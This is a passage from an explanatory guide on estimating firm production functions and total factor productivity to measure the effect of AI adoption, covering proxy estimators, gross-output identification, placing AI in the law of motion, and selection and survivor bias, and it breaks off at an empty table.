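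If the assumption holds, w can be inferred exactly from this year's labour, capital and materials, so last year's values cannot improve the prediction of this year's output. A researcher can test this by adding last year's values to the regression in step 1 and checking whether they matter. *Production Function Estimation without Invertibility* (Doraszelski and Li, 2025) applies this test to Spanish manufacturing firms from 1990 to 2006 and American manufacturing industries from 1958 to 2018, and rejects the assumption by a wide margin in both. Spanish manufacturing is not unusual, so a researcher with a panel of AI adopters should probably expect the same result.

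If materials capture only part of last year's w, the missing part ends up in u. The firm knew all of last year's w when it ordered this year's capital, so capital is correlated with u and the first condition in step 4 fails. The condition on last year's labour still holds, because labour was in the step 1 regression and a regression's errors are uncorrelated with the variables in it.

The remedy is to include next year's capital in the step 1 polynomial as well. For the current year, the researcher then uses recorded output y in place of F in step 2, because calculating F for a firm's final year would require the following year's capital stock, which has not been recorded yet. If the law of motion is linear, this removes the bias completely, however badly materials track productivity. If it is nonlinear, some bias remains, but it is of a smaller order. Adding variables that describe demand,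 such as market share, location or export status, reduces the remaining bias further but makes the estimates noisier.

This fix still requires that a firm's future productivity depend only on its present productivity. But productivity and demand may evolve together, for instance when a firm moves upmarket and its products become both costlier to make and more popular. Doraszelski and Li (2025), in *A Generalized Control Function Approach to Production Function Estimation*, simulated this in 1,000 datasets of 5,000 firms over 20 years. The average log markup was 0.25, and the traditional procedure, even with next year's capital added, overstated it by 0.128, about half of its true value. Because the other parts of the markup formula come straight from the accounts, the error lies in the elasticity of the variable input, which was about 14 per cent too high. If the labour elasticity of 0.8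 in the running example were too high by the same proportion, correcting it would reduce the adopter's gap from 3.2 points to 2.4.

Their alternative estimates the elasticity without recovering w. The researcher picks a variable that changes the firm's input use for reasons unrelated to its productivity. In the simulation, this was the price the firm paid for its variable input. She controls flexibly for capital and for past inputs and prices, which leaves only the unexpected part of this year's price. She then estimates the elasticity from how output responds to the changes in input use that this unexpected part caused. The bias in the log markup was 0.051 with second-degree polynomials as controls and −0.0006 with fourth-degree polynomials.

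The simulation shows that the traditional method's bias can be large, but not how large it is in real data, because Doraszelski and Li chose how strongly demand and productivity moved together. The new method also needs input prices for each firm, which few datasets have, and is less precise than the traditional one when the traditional assumptions hold. This loss of precision mattered little in the simulation because each dataset had 100,000 observations.

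The law of motion can also fail for reasons unrelated to demand. *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Production Functions Invariant to Productivity Dynamics* (2026) finds that the Ackerberg procedure overstates the materials elasticity when productivity depends on more than last year's value, and that a larger sample does not fix this. AI may well cause this failure. If a firm reorganises for two years before the gains arrive, last year's productivity predicts this year's poorly, and the researcher needs to include adoption in the law of motion.

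### Gross output needs a second equation

All of this has concerned value added. Putting materials into the production function itself gives

y = b_l · l + b_k · k + b_m · m + w + e

Materials are now both an input and the proxy. To estimate b_m, the researcher needs a variable that shifts the materials order and is unrelated to u. Gandhi, Navarro and Rivers (2020) prove in *On the Identification of Gross Output Production Functions* that a panel of outputs and inputs contains no such variable. Once she holds constant this year's labour and capital and last year's inputs, the order varies only because of u and price changes that affect all firms alike.

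A Cobb-Douglas example shows the problem. A firm that takes prices as given spends a fixed fraction of its planned revenue on materials, so planned output and materials move one for one. Suppose the true elasticities are 0.35 for labour, 0.15 for capital and 0.5 for materials. Any blend of the true function with the equation "output equals materials" fits the data equally well. Giving the materials equation a weight of one fifth produces elasticities of 0.28, 0.12 and 0.6. Every firm's estimated productivity shrinks by a fifth, and the conditions in step 4 still hold. An adopter's TFP gap of 1.6 points in gross output becomes 1.3, and the researcher cannot tell from the accounts which is right.

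Changes over time in the price of materials could in principle solve this identification problem. But when Gandhi and colleagues simulated panels of up to 500 firms and 50 years, with twice the price variation they saw in Chilean data, the estimates were still badly biased. Ackerberg and colleagues advise against using their procedure on gross output unless firms use materials in fixed proportion to output, as a cannery uses a fixed amount of metal per can. Researchers have often done so anyway, and Schrimpf (2022) complains in his lecture slides, *Estimating Production Functions*, that they repeatedly use these estimators without thinking through the assumptions.

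The remedy of Gandhi and colleagues starts from how a firm decides what to buy. A firm that takes prices as given buys materials until the last pound it spends brings in one pound of expected revenue. With Cobb-Douglas, this implies

log(materials spending / revenue) = log(b_m) + log(E) − e

where E is the average of exp(e), a small correction for the fact that the firm orders its materials before it knows e. So b_m is roughly the average share of materials in revenue, and the variation around that average gives e. The researcher subtracts b_m · m and e from output. Only labour, capital and w remain, and she can estimate their two elasticities from the law of motion much as before.

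Their general version lets the materials elasticity differ between firms. The researcher fits the log share to the log of a polynomial in l, k and m by nonlinear least squares. The residuals give e and therefore E, and dividing the fitted polynomial by E gives each firm's elasticity. Since an elasticity is a slope, she integrates it over m to get the contribution of materials to output. This takes little computing because the integral of a polynomial is another polynomial.

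On Colombian and Chilean plants, this method gave elasticities of 0.50 to 0.67 for materials, 0.22 to 0.52 for labour and 0.04 to 0.16 for capital, with returns to scale of 0.99 to 1.15. Least squares overstated the materials elasticity by 34 per cent on average, which distorted comparisons between groups of plants. Plants that imported inputs were 1 per cent more productive than others in Colombia and 6 per cent in Chile when estimated by least squares, but 8 and 13 per cent when estimated by the share method. A study comparing AI adopters with other firms could likewise miss most of a real productivity gap if it uses gross output and gets b_m wrong.

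In simulations, the share method had little bias even when the costs of adjusting materials reached almost 10 per cent of gross output. Market power is a bigger problem. A markup pushes the revenue share of materials below their elasticity, so the simple share equation gives 0.375 instead of 0.5 for the firm in the earlier markup example. *On the Non-Identification of Revenue Production Functions* (2022) shows that, under general conditions, a researcher who observes revenue but not output quantities can recover neither the production function nor productivity when firms set their own prices.

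### Other ways to get the elasticities

The simplest alternative avoids regression and takes each input's share of total cost as its elasticity. A researcher can compute these shares for an industry with only a few dozen firms, where a proxy estimator would be too noisy to use, and unobserved demand shocks don't matter. The method is least reliable for capital, because firms cannot adjust it freely and the researcher has to impute its annual cost. Averaging the shares over several years and all firms in an industry helps, since some firms have too much capital when others have too little, but this balance is harder to believe of AI adopters in the middle of a building programme.

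Dynamic panel methods keep the law of motion and drop the proxy. Suppose that w = r · w₋₁ + u. Subtracting r times last year's production function from this year's removes w:

y − r · y₋₁ = b_l · (l − r · l₋₁) + b_k · (k − r · k₋₁) + u + e − r · e₋₁

The researcher estimates r and the elasticities together, again using this year's capital and past inputs as instruments. She doesn't need to infer w from materials, so the method allows for unseen demand and input prices, and she can remove productivity differences between firms that never change. But she must assume that w follows a linear law of motion, she cannot separate w from e, and correcting for firms that exit is much harder. For gross output, the method works only if something besides w affects how much material a firm orders. Gandhi and colleagues found that it broke down when materials were fully flexible and improved as adjustment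 costs rose, whereas their own share method did well throughout.

Survey forecasts can also be used to infer productivity, because a manager who forecasts next year's sales and staffing indirectly reveals how productive she expects the firm to be. This approach is useful for studying AI because several of the surveys that measure AI adoption already ask executives what they expect from it. But it depends on managers forecasting well. In the simulations of *Production function estimation using subjective expectations data*, a flexible estimator that relies on the scalar unobservable assumption was accurate when firms misjudged their productivity slightly, but became less accurate as the misjudgement grew. Executives' expectations about AI are probably biased.

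For most AI panels, the Ackerberg procedure on value added seems a sensible default, with next year's capital in the first stage and cost shares as a check. The choice between the two methods hardly affects the AI estimate when they give similar elasticities, but the author should report the AI effect under both when they differ.

### Warning signs

A reader can spot many failures from the elasticities alone, and a study that doesn't report them deserves suspicion. The following signs suggest an estimate has gone wrong.

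- The elasticities are implausible. A value-added estimate with labour near 1 and capital near 0 may be the false solution. A capital elasticity that is merely low may come from a badly measured capital stock. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2016), in *Production Function Estimation and Capital Measurement Error*, deal with this by using past investment as an instrument for capital, which requires no extra data. Returns to scale far below 1 often mean that the researcher has used revenue as output.
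- The answer depends on where the search starts. Kim, Luo and Su (2019), in *A robust approach to estimating production functions*, replicated the Ackerberg simulations and found that in samples of ordinary size the estimates can be hard to tell apart from the false solution. Using inputs from further back as additional instruments made them stable. In *Production Function Estimation Robust to Flexible Timing of Labor Input*, Kim, Luo and Su (2019) also warn that past labour may carry too little information to pin down the labour elasticity. The researcher should start the search from a grid of values and report the minimum reached from each.
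- The estimates jump between value added and gross output. If bought-in inputs take half of gross output, the labour elasticity and the AI gap should both roughly halve. A modest discrepancy means little, but a gap that changes sign, or one that is larger in gross output, probably reflects a misestimated materials elasticity.
- The estimates change with the proxy. Materials, fuel and electricity should all give the same w. On real Chilean data, Ackerberg and colleagues got fairly similar results from all three with their own method and more variable ones with Levinsohn and Petrin's.
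- Last year's inputs help to predict output in step 1. This means that the proxy does not fully reveal w, and given how decisively the Spanish and American data failed the test, its absence from a study is no comfort.

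## Where to put AI in the model

The procedure in the previous section produces elasticities and a TFP figure for every firm without any data on AI. To estimate what AI contributes, a researcher has to add a measure of AI use, a, somewhere in the model. This measure can be a yes/no indicator or the log of a quantity, such as the number of AI staff.

She can treat AI as one more input in the production function:

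y = b_l · l + b_k · k + b_a · a + w + e

She can leave the production function alone and let last year's AI use shift this year's productivity, through the law of motion:

w = g(w₋₁, a₋₁) + u

Or she can estimate TFP without AI and afterwards regress it on AI use:

TFP = c · a + other variables + error

This two-step approach is the easiest because it works even with TFP figures that someone else computed, but its steps contradict each other. It is usually better to put AI in the law of motion.

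### AI staff as an input

Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, split each firm's workforce into AI staff and everyone else. They searched 460 million job records for terms such as "machine learning" and matched the employers to the accounts of 3,502 listed US firms for 2010 to 2023. Then they regressed log sales on the logs of materials, capital, AI staff and other staff, controlling for industry, year, advertising and research spending. They also included the share of AI staff at the firms each company had hired its AI staff from, because they mainly wanted to know whether people who change jobs bring AI knowledge with them. The table shows their elasticities, with standard errors in brackets for AI staff.

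| | All firms | Without Californian firms |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | 0.498 | 0.528 |
| Capital | 0.326 | 0.303 |
| Other staff | 0.223 | 0.222 |
| AI staff | 0.014 (0.006) | 0.005 (0.007) |

At face value, 10 per cent more AI staff raises sales by 0.14 per cent. That is a large effect, because AI staff are only about 0.2 per cent of the workers in the data. What one more worker adds is proportional to the elasticity divided by the number of workers, so an extra AI employee would add (0.014 / 0.2) / (0.223 / 99.8), or about 31 times as much as any other extra employee. AI engineers earn a lot, but not 31 times the average. At the bottom of the confidence interval the ratio is between 4 and 5, which is easier to believe.

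It seems more likely that productive firms hire AI staff. Wang and colleagues used least squares, so their equation doesn't control for w, and they compared firms within an industry rather than each firm with its own past. They used instruments for the hiring-source measure but not for the number of AI staff. In those regressions, the coefficient on the number of AI staff ranged from −0.006 to 0.023. The estimate also falls by almost two-thirds without the 400 or so Californian firms.

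Some firms have no AI staff, and the log of zero is undefined, so Wang and colleagues added half of the smallest positive value to every observation. If the smallest positive value is one employee, a firm's first AI hire triples its adjusted AI staff count from 0.5 to 1.5, and the equation predicts 1.5 per cent more sales. For the 101st hire, it predicts 0.014 per cent more. Much of the coefficient therefore probably reflects the difference between firms with no AI staff and firms with a few, and adding a different constant would change the estimate.

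A proxy estimator handles an AI input much as it handles labour. The researcher adds the AI input, a, to the polynomial in step 1, subtracts b_a · a along with the other inputs in step 2, and adds a condition in step 4 that u is unrelated to last year's AI input. This makes most sense for AI that the firm buys by the unit and that stops helping when the firm stops paying, such as computing time.

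Treating AI as an input makes less sense when it is measured by a yes/no indicator. De Loecker (2010), in *A Note on Detecting Learning by Exporting*, objected to treating a firm's export status as an input, for two reasons that apply equally to AI. First, every firm that starts exporting would raise its output by the same percentage, with no uncertainty. Second, in a Cobb-Douglas function, a firm could replace workers or machines with being an exporter.

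### AI in the law of motion

Economists faced the same choice with research spending. The traditional method, which Griliches proposed in 1979 and hundreds of studies have followed, is to build a stock of knowledge from past research budgets and add it to the production function. Doraszelski and Jaumandreu (2013), in *R&D and Productivity*, replaced the stock with a model in which this year's research spending raises the firm's expected productivity next year. Chance determines how far actual productivity differs from that expectation.

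They estimated the model for 1,870 Spanish manufacturing firms in nine industries during the 1990s, with separate laws of motion for firms that did research and firms that didn't. Depending on the industry, between 25 and 75 per cent of the variance in productivity came from shocks that firms could not have predicted when they set their research budgets, so two firms with identical budgets could end up with very different productivity. The effect of research also depended on how productive the firm already was, and was often larger for more productive firms. AI projects are probably at least as uncertain, and a law of motion allows for that uncertainty while a single elasticity does not.

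The main change to the procedure is in step 3, where the researcher adds a₋₁ and a₋₁ times w₋₁ to the regression of the trial w on w₋₁, its square and its cube. The residual is the new u, and the conditions in step 4 stay the same. The method works well on simulated data. In *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?*, Agyekum (2026) put AI exposure in the law of motion of an artificial Canadian panel and recovered elasticities of 0.58 and 0.34, where the true values were 0.60 and 0.30.

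The method assumes that the firm chose a₋₁ before it learned u. This is reasonable for a research budget, or for a team of engineers who need a year to become useful. It is harder to defend for a subscription that a manager buys in March and the staff use in April. If gains arrive within the year, the equation should include this year's a. The firm may have bought the subscription in response to u, so the researcher has to use last year's AI use as an instrument for this year's. The effect of unmeasured AI use, such as use through employees' private accounts, stays in u.

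Firms also tend to do several things at once. De Loecker added both exporting and investment to the law of motion and let the two interact. Across Slovenian manufacturing, doing both raised the next year's productivity by an average of 3.7 per cent beyond their separate effects, with industry figures ranging from 1.1 to 7.8 per cent. Similarly, if a firm adopts AI while replacing its machinery, the AI coefficient would include some of the effect of the new machines unless the model also had an investment term.

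### The coefficient is not the effect

Suppose that productivity, in log points, follows

w = 0.8 · w₋₁ + 0.5 · a₋₁ + u

where a is 1 for a firm that uses AI and 0 otherwise. After one year of use the firm is 0.5 per cent more productive than it would have been. In the second year it keeps 80 per cent of that gain and adds another 0.5, which makes 0.9. The third year gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.2. The gain approaches 0.5 / (1 − 0.8) = 2.5 per cent, and the firm gets halfway there in about three years. A reader who takes the coefficient of 0.5 for the effect of AI understates the long-run gain by a factor of five.

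The long-run figure depends heavily on persistence, the 0.8 in the equation. In the table, the yearly AI term stays at 0.5 and only persistence changes. Gains are in per cent.

| Years of AI use | Persistence 0.7 | Persistence 0.8 | Persistence 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Long run | 1.7 | 2.5 | 5.0 |

After three years the columns differ by at most 0.3 points, which is much too small to detect in firm data, but in the long run the effect in one column is three times that in another. If persistence is exactly 1, the effect never levels off, and AI adds 0.5 per cent every year. Most AI panels have only a few years of data after adoption, so a long-run effect computed from one is mostly an extrapolation from how quickly other productivity differences fade.

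AI gains may not fade at that rate. A firm that has rebuilt its billing around AI will probably keep the improvement longer than it keeps the gains from a lucky year. Researchers can allow for this by giving AI users their own persistence rate, which is what the a₋₁ · w₋₁ term does, or by using separate indicators for the first year of use and for later years. With such terms the gain differs across firms, and the simplest way to report it is to run the estimated law of motion forward for each adopter, with AI and without, and average the differences.

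In the running example, the adopter is 3.2 points more productive than a similar firm. If the adopter has used AI for three years and persistence is 0.8, the yearly AI term would have to be 1.3 points to account for the whole gap. A term of 0.5 points would account for 1.2 points of the gap.

### Why the two-step regression contradicts itself

Zeng, Wang and Sun (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity*, studied more than 3,000 listed Chinese firms from 2016 to 2022. They estimated each firm's TFP with Wooldridge's one-step proxy estimator, then regressed next year's TFP on an index of the firm's AI capability, controlling for total assets, debt, market valuation, and firm and year fixed effects. The index adds up three standardised measures: how often the annual report mentions AI, the share of the firm's job advertisements that ask for AI skills, and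 the value of its AI-related assets. They also measured "readiness", which is how far AI has spread in the firm's technical fields, on a scale from 0 to 1, by counting how often patents in those fields also fall into AI classes.

The coefficient on AI capability is −0.030, and readiness offsets it by up to 0.016. Zeng and colleagues conclude that AI raises productivity where readiness is high, but the combined coefficient is negative even at the maximum readiness of 1 (−0.014). At average readiness, a firm whose AI index is one standard deviation higher has 1.4 per cent lower TFP the next year. They also used the number of AI policies in the firm's province as an instrument for AI capability. That regression implies about a third lower TFP for the same difference in the index, which is implausibly large. The statistic for the instrument's strength is 8.1, below the usual rule of thumb of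 10.

Their description of the TFP estimation does not mention AI. Proxy estimators, including Wooldridge's, rely on a law of motion for productivity. If AI is absent from it, the researcher has assumed that a firm's productivity evolves in the same way whether or not it uses AI. If she then finds in the second step that AI changes productivity, that result contradicts the assumption behind her TFP figures.

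Leaving AI out tends to raise the estimated capital elasticity. Suppose AI does raise productivity, so that w = r · w₋₁ + c · a₋₁ + u. A researcher who leaves AI out computes an innovation equal to u + c · a₋₁, and in step 4 she looks for elasticities that make this sum unrelated to capital. But firms often buy equipment in the year they adopt AI, and the equipment comes into use a year later, just as the AI gain arrives. Capital and the sum then rise together, and she can remove the correlation only by raising the capital elasticity until capital accounts for part of the AI gain. When she computes TFP, she therefore subtracts too much for the adopters' extra capital.

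De Loecker measured the size of this error for exporting, using the accounts of 7,915 Slovenian manufacturing firms from 1994 to 2000. Leaving exporting out of the law of motion raised the estimated capital elasticity by an average of 30 per cent across 16 industries, and the labour elasticity by an average of about 12 per cent. In chemicals, the estimated capital elasticity was 0.37 instead of 0.27. New exporters' capital grew by over a third more than other firms' within three or four years. Correcting the law of motion added between 1.1 and 7.4 per cent, depending on the industry, to the estimated productivity gain after four years of exporting. Many earlier studies had found no gain from exporting, and De Loecker argues that their methods were biased towards that result.

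If AI distorted the elasticities as much as exporting did, the labour elasticity in the running example would be 0.784 instead of 0.7, and the capital elasticity 0.39 instead of 0.3. The adopter's TFP gap would then be 10 − 0.784 × 8 − 0.39 × 4 = 2.2 points instead of 3.2. AI probably distorts the elasticities less than exporting did, at least where adopters rent their computing, because new exporters expanded a great deal.

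Comparing adopters with similar firms before and after adoption does not remove the error. *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Production Functions Invariant to Productivity Dynamics* derives what such a comparison measures in a large sample:

estimated effect = true effect − (error in b_k) · Δk − (error in b_l) · Δl

Here Δk and Δl are the growth in adopters' capital and labour minus the growth in comparison firms'. The estimate is right only if the elasticities are right or AI leaves hiring and investment unchanged. When adopters expand, both errors are usually positive, so the estimate is too low. It can also be too high, for example when adopters that have always owned a lot of capital replace their servers with rented ones. The capital elasticity is then too high while Δk is negative. If the elasticity is 0.09 too high and Δk is −10 points, the error adds 0.9 points to the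 estimate.

The study by Zeng and colleagues is especially vulnerable because the asset component of its AI index counts servers, computers, chips and software. At least the hardware is also part of the capital stock, so a firm that scores higher on AI also tends to have more capital. If the capital elasticity were 0.05 too high, a firm whose capital grew by 20 points more than others' would appear 1 point less productive, an error equal to most of the 1.4 points they estimate. Their control for total assets removes some of this error, but it is hard to say how much.

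A researcher loses little by putting AI in the law of motion if AI turns out to have no effect. The researcher can test whether all the AI terms are jointly zero, and if they are, the two-step estimate was harmless. Using residuals from least squares or from a regression with firm fixed effects does not avoid the problem. De Loecker points out that least squares treats productivity as independent of anything the firm did before. A fixed effect treats productivity as a constant plus noise, so it averages a lasting gain over the years before and after adoption.

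### When AI changes what the firm buys

AI can change the relation between materials and productivity that the researcher uses to infer w. If she infers the wrong w, correcting the law of motion does not help.

Suppose a firm that is 1 point more productive than another with the same staff and equipment orders 2 points more materials. A factory installs AI software that forecasts its needs and stops it from over-ordering, so it buys 3 points less at any level of productivity. If adopters are rare, the polynomial in step 1 still describes the other firms' behaviour, and the researcher infers that the factory is 1.5 points less productive than it is. Those 1.5 points of output go into e, the noise that the procedure discards. An AI subscription paid out of the materials budget has the opposite effect. If it adds 2 points to the firm's purchases, the inferred productivity is 1 point too high.

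The remedy is to add AI use to the polynomial in step 1, including its products with labour, capital and materials, so that adopters get their own relation between orders and productivity. De Loecker did this for exporters. The results still include the effect of AI, because the fitted value F is still a prediction of output, and adopters' output is higher if AI works. The estimates become somewhat less precise, because the polynomial grows from 19 terms to 34.

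The remedy works only if AI changes purchasing in the same way at every adopter with the same a. One adopter may use AI to trim its orders while another uses it to write advertisements, and a yes/no indicator cannot separate them. This difference is a second unseen influence on materials, so the scalar unobservable assumption fails again. Pricing tools are a particular worry, because a firm that raises its prices orders less even if its efficiency is unchanged. *Reexamining the De Loecker & Warzynski (2012) method for estimating markups* (Doraszelski and Jaumandreu, 2023) shows that the proxy procedure generally requires the researcher to observe each firm's markup and control for it. An AI indicator captures only the average difference in markups between adopters and others.

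Miles-Touya (2025) shows that, in a Cobb-Douglas model where firms choose labour and materials freely, productivity inferred from labour should equal productivity inferred from materials. If the two agree among non-adopters but differ among adopters, AI has probably changed the demand for one of the inputs. The comparison does not show which, though AI that replaces clerks would affect demand for labour more than demand for materials.

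The other check uses the dynamic panel method, which doesn't rely on a proxy that AI could disturb. Jaumandreu (2024), in *Robust Production Function Estimation when there is Market Power*, proves that the dynamic panel and proxy estimates must agree, apart from sampling error, if both are to be trusted. Agreement isn't sufficient, though, because both methods use a law of motion for productivity. If AI is missing from that law in both, they may give the same wrong elasticities.

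### When AI changes the elasticities

The models so far let AI change productivity, w, but not the output elasticities. This describes AI poorly when it takes over tasks. If software does the invoicing, the output elasticity of labour falls and that of computing rises, by amounts that differ across firms.

Suppose adoption lowers the labour elasticity from 0.70 to 0.65 and raises the capital elasticity from 0.30 to 0.35. If one adopter has twice as much capital per worker as another, a difference of 69 log points, the change raises its output by 0.05 × 69 = 3.5 points more than the other's. That is larger than the TFP gap in the running example. A single AI coefficient would average the two gains, and the average would change with the mix of firms in the sample. The change would have little effect on the adopter in the running example, because its capital per worker is only 4 points below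 average. Its TFP gap would be 3.4 instead of 3.2.

AI may also make each worker more effective, as if the firm had 5 per cent more staff. Economists call this labour-augmenting productivity. In a Cobb-Douglas function it has the same effect as a 3.5-point rise in w, so the two cannot be distinguished. The distinction matters when firms cannot easily replace labour with capital. If a 1 per cent rise in wages makes a firm cut its ratio of labour to capital by only half a per cent, the same 5 per cent gain lowers the labour elasticity from 0.70 to 0.69. Each firm then has two kinds of unseen productivity, and one proxy is not enough to recover both. *A System Approach to Structural Identification of Production Functions with Multi-Dimensional Productivity* (2023) extends the proxy method to this case without using price differences between firms, which most datasets don't record.

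The most direct test is to estimate the elasticities separately for the years before and after AI arrived, and separately for adopters and non-adopters. Adopters may have differed from other firms all along, so the test should compare how much each group's elasticities changed. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.02, the change between two periods has a standard error of 0.028, and a true shift of 0.05 is less than two standard errors. Failing to find a shift is therefore weak evidence that none occurred. Wang and colleagues had enough data to detect a regional difference. When they dropped the Californian firms, the materials elasticity rose by 0.03, ten times its standard error, so one set of elasticities probably does not fit both Silicon Valley and the rest of the country.

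Cost ratios give a simpler test. A firm that adjusts labour and materials freely sets the ratio of its wage bill to its materials spending equal to the ratio of the two elasticities. Productivity and the markup cancel out, as do wages and materials prices if the function is Cobb-Douglas. With elasticities of 0.35 for labour and 0.5 for materials, the ratio is 0.7. If the ratio falls at adopters and not at similar firms, the adopters' elasticities have probably changed. The researcher should first take AI subscriptions out of materials, because they lower the ratio even if the elasticities stay the same, and check that the adopters have not outsourced more work.

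Another option is the translog function, which adds squares and products of the inputs:

y = b_l · l + b_k · k + b_ll · l² + b_kk · k² + b_lk · l · k + w + e

The labour elasticity is then b_l + 2 · b_ll · l + b_lk · k, so it varies with the firm's labour and capital. Step 4 needs five conditions instead of two, and the three added are usually based on k², l₋₁² and k · l₋₁. Cobb-Douglas is the special case in which the three extra coefficients are zero.

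A translog lets elasticities differ between large and small firms, but not between an adopter and a non-adopter with the same inputs. To allow that difference, the researcher adds a · (d_l · l + d_k · k) to the production function, keeps AI in the law of motion, and adds a condition for each new coefficient. With inputs measured relative to the average firm, the law of motion gives the gain for an average adopter, and d_l and d_k show how much the gain changes with a firm's labour and capital. If either is clearly different from zero, a single percentage for the effect of AI on TFP is misleading, and the study should report the gain for several kinds of firm, such as those with low and high capital per worker.

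## Separating AI's effect from which firms adopt and survive

A proxy-variable estimator corrects for how managers choose labour, capital and materials, but not for how they choose AI. The law of motion helps because it compares an adopter with firms that were equally productive last year, so any advantage already in last year's w does not count as a gain from AI. But equally productive firms can have different prospects, which may also affect whether they adopt AI.

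Suppose a parts maker signs a long contract in December that will keep its machines running at full capacity from the spring. Because the money is assured, the owner buys AI planning software the same month. The next year, the firm's productivity is 1 point higher than the previous year's figure predicted, entirely because of the contract. The previous year's w does not reflect the contract, which had not yet affected production, so the researcher estimates an AI term of 1 point. With a persistence of 0.8, that implies a long-run effect of 5 points. The owner probably also ordered machines because of the contract, which would make the next year's capital correlate with u and bias the elasticities too.

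The researcher has to assume that, among firms with equal productivity last year, adopters had no more reason than non-adopters to expect a better year, apart from AI itself. That assumption may be nearly true when AI is a cheap subscription, but it fails when a new chief executive buys AI and closes the worst plant in the same quarter.

### Head starts that last and head starts that fade

Suppose the adopter in the running example has used AI for three years and is 3.2 points more productive than a similar firm. It was already 2 points ahead in the year before it adopted. If the researcher compares each firm with its own past, she assumes the 2-point lead would have lasted and attributes the other 1.2 points to AI. If she uses the law of motion with a persistence of 0.8, she expects the earlier lead to have shrunk to 2 × 0.8³ = 1.0 point by now and attributes 2.2 points to AI.

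The correct estimate of AI's effect depends on whether the adopting firm was already ahead for a lasting reason, such as a good location, or a temporary one, such as a lucky year. Records from well before adoption help distinguish the two, since a lead that has held at 2 points for five years will probably continue.

The law of motion can also overstate AI's effect. Suppose a firm is normally 2 points ahead of its industry but has a bad year that leaves it level, and its manager responds by buying AI. If a fifth of the gap closes each year, the firm would regain 0.4 points the next year even without AI. A law of motion in which every firm reverts to the same average does not predict that recovery, so the 0.4 points are counted as an effect of AI. Comparing the firm with its own past has the same problem if the "before" period is mainly the bad year.

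*Identifying Treatment Effects on Productivity*, by Chen, Liao and Schurter (2023), offers another way to avoid the contradiction in the two-step regression. In the model, each firm has two productivity paths, one with the technology and one without, and the accounts show only the one it is on. In the year a firm switches, last year's productivity may predict this year's poorly. Chen, Liao and Schurter therefore estimate the production function only from years in which a firm's status stayed the same, then match each adopter to a non-adopter that was equally productive in the year before the switch. Their method lets a firm adopt because of its past productivity, but assumes it decides before it learns of this year's unexpected change in productivity, so the parts maker's contract would still bias their estimate.

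They applied this to Chinese manufacturers that digitalised production. The average effect was positive for three years and negative afterwards, but never statistically significant. A simple regression on the same data gave a significant loss. The method needs many firms that have used the technology for at least two consecutive years, and most generative AI panels are only now beginning to include such firms.

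### When failed adopters disappear

Firms that close leave the data, which biases the estimated elasticities. Olley and Pakes's exit correction addresses this bias. In their model, the owner keeps the firm open as long as its productivity stays above a threshold. The threshold is lower for a firm with more capital, because it can expect larger future profits at any given level of productivity. The correction adds two steps to estimating the production function.

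1. Before step 2, estimate each firm's probability of surviving into the next year, P. This takes a logit, a regression for yes/no outcomes, of survival on a polynomial in the firm's inputs and its AI use.
2. In step 3, add last year's P to the regression of the trial w, along with its products with w₋₁ and a₋₁.

P, the probability that a firm survives, stands in for the exit threshold, which the researcher cannot observe. Suppose that productivity innovations follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15 log points, and that firms with the worst innovations exit. The average innovation among survivors is then 1.6 log points for firms with a 95 per cent chance of surviving and 4.1 for firms with an 85 per cent chance. If the second group has 100 log points less capital and the same labour, its survivors' average innovation is 2.5 points higher, and an estimate that does not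 control for P puts the capital elasticity about 0.025 too low.

Economists noticed a flaw in the correction only recently. Most researchers build the capital stock by the perpetual inventory method, which adds each year's investment to what remains of the old stock. Hahn, Liao and Ridder (2022), in *Identification and the Influence Function of Olley and Pakes' (1996) Production Function*, show that the estimator depends on an extra restriction, especially when capital is measured this way. Utamaru (2026), in *Selection Bias and Identification in Production Function Estimation*, explains why. For a given w₋₁, the survival probability P depends only on the threshold, which depends only on capital. Two firms with the same w₋₁ and the same P therefore have the same capital, so no variation in capital remains to estimate its elasticity. When firms settle labour in advance, the Ackerberg procedure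 and the share method have the same problem, and the labour elasticity can't be estimated either.

Utamaru's remedy uses a demand shock that arrives after the firm has committed its inputs but before it decides whether to close, so the shock affects survival but not capital. In Japanese food processing, this raised the estimated capital elasticity from 0.258 to 0.328, while the standard correction changed estimates by less than 0.02. Across 177 industries, the average correction was 0.015 with a standard deviation of 0.148, so much of the change in any one industry may be noise. Underestimating the capital elasticity inflates the measured TFP of firms with a lot of capital. If the estimate is 0.07 too low, an adopter with 20 points more capital than its rivals looks 1.4 points more productive than it is.

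Exit also distorts the AI estimate directly. Suppose that AI has no effect on average. Of 100 adopters, half gain 6 points and half lose 6, and 5 per cent of the winners close but 20 per cent of the losers do. About 48 winners and 40 losers survive, with an average gain of 0.5 points. If 5 per cent of non-adopters close regardless of their productivity, comparing survivors makes AI appear to raise productivity. The same bias arises when losers stay in business but stop using AI, if the survey asks only about current use. Researchers can avoid this second problem by counting every firm that ever adopted AI as an adopter.

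Survivor bias can also make the estimated gain from AI too small. If AI cuts costs enough to keep weak firms open, the surviving adopters include firms that would otherwise have closed. Takeovers have a similar effect, because a start-up that succeeds with AI and sells itself to a larger company disappears from the data just like one that failed. A researcher should find out how many exits were closures before drawing conclusions about the direction of the bias.

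### Five remedies

Researchers mostly use one of five designs to separate the effect of AI from the reasons firms adopt it. Each design compares a different set of firms and relies on a different assumption.

| Design | Comparison | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Rich controls | Adopters and non-adopters with the same recorded characteristics | Nothing unrecorded affects both adoption and productivity |
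| Firm fixed effects | Each firm with its own past | Other differences between adopters and non-adopters stay constant |
| Instrument | Firms that some outside factor pushed towards AI, and the rest | The factor affects productivity only through AI |
| Staggered difference-in-differences | New adopters and firms that have not adopted, before and after | Without AI both groups would have changed equally, and adopters do not affect the others |
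| Earlier exposure and ChatGPT | Firms with more and less work that AI can do, before and after November 2022 | Without generative AI, the change would not have varied with exposure |

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, a study of US manufacturing by McElheran and colleagues, uses the first three. It covers about 28,500 plants in 2021, averaging 170 employees, and a separate panel of about 55,000 firms in 2012 and 2017. The AI is mostly machine vision, predictive maintenance and similar tools from before ChatGPT. For the plants, the study combines all the answers about AI into one index. The table shows how value added differs between plants, or changes within firms, when the index is one standard deviation higher. Each of the first five rows keeps the controls of the row above.

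| Estimate | Difference in value added, log points |
|---|---|
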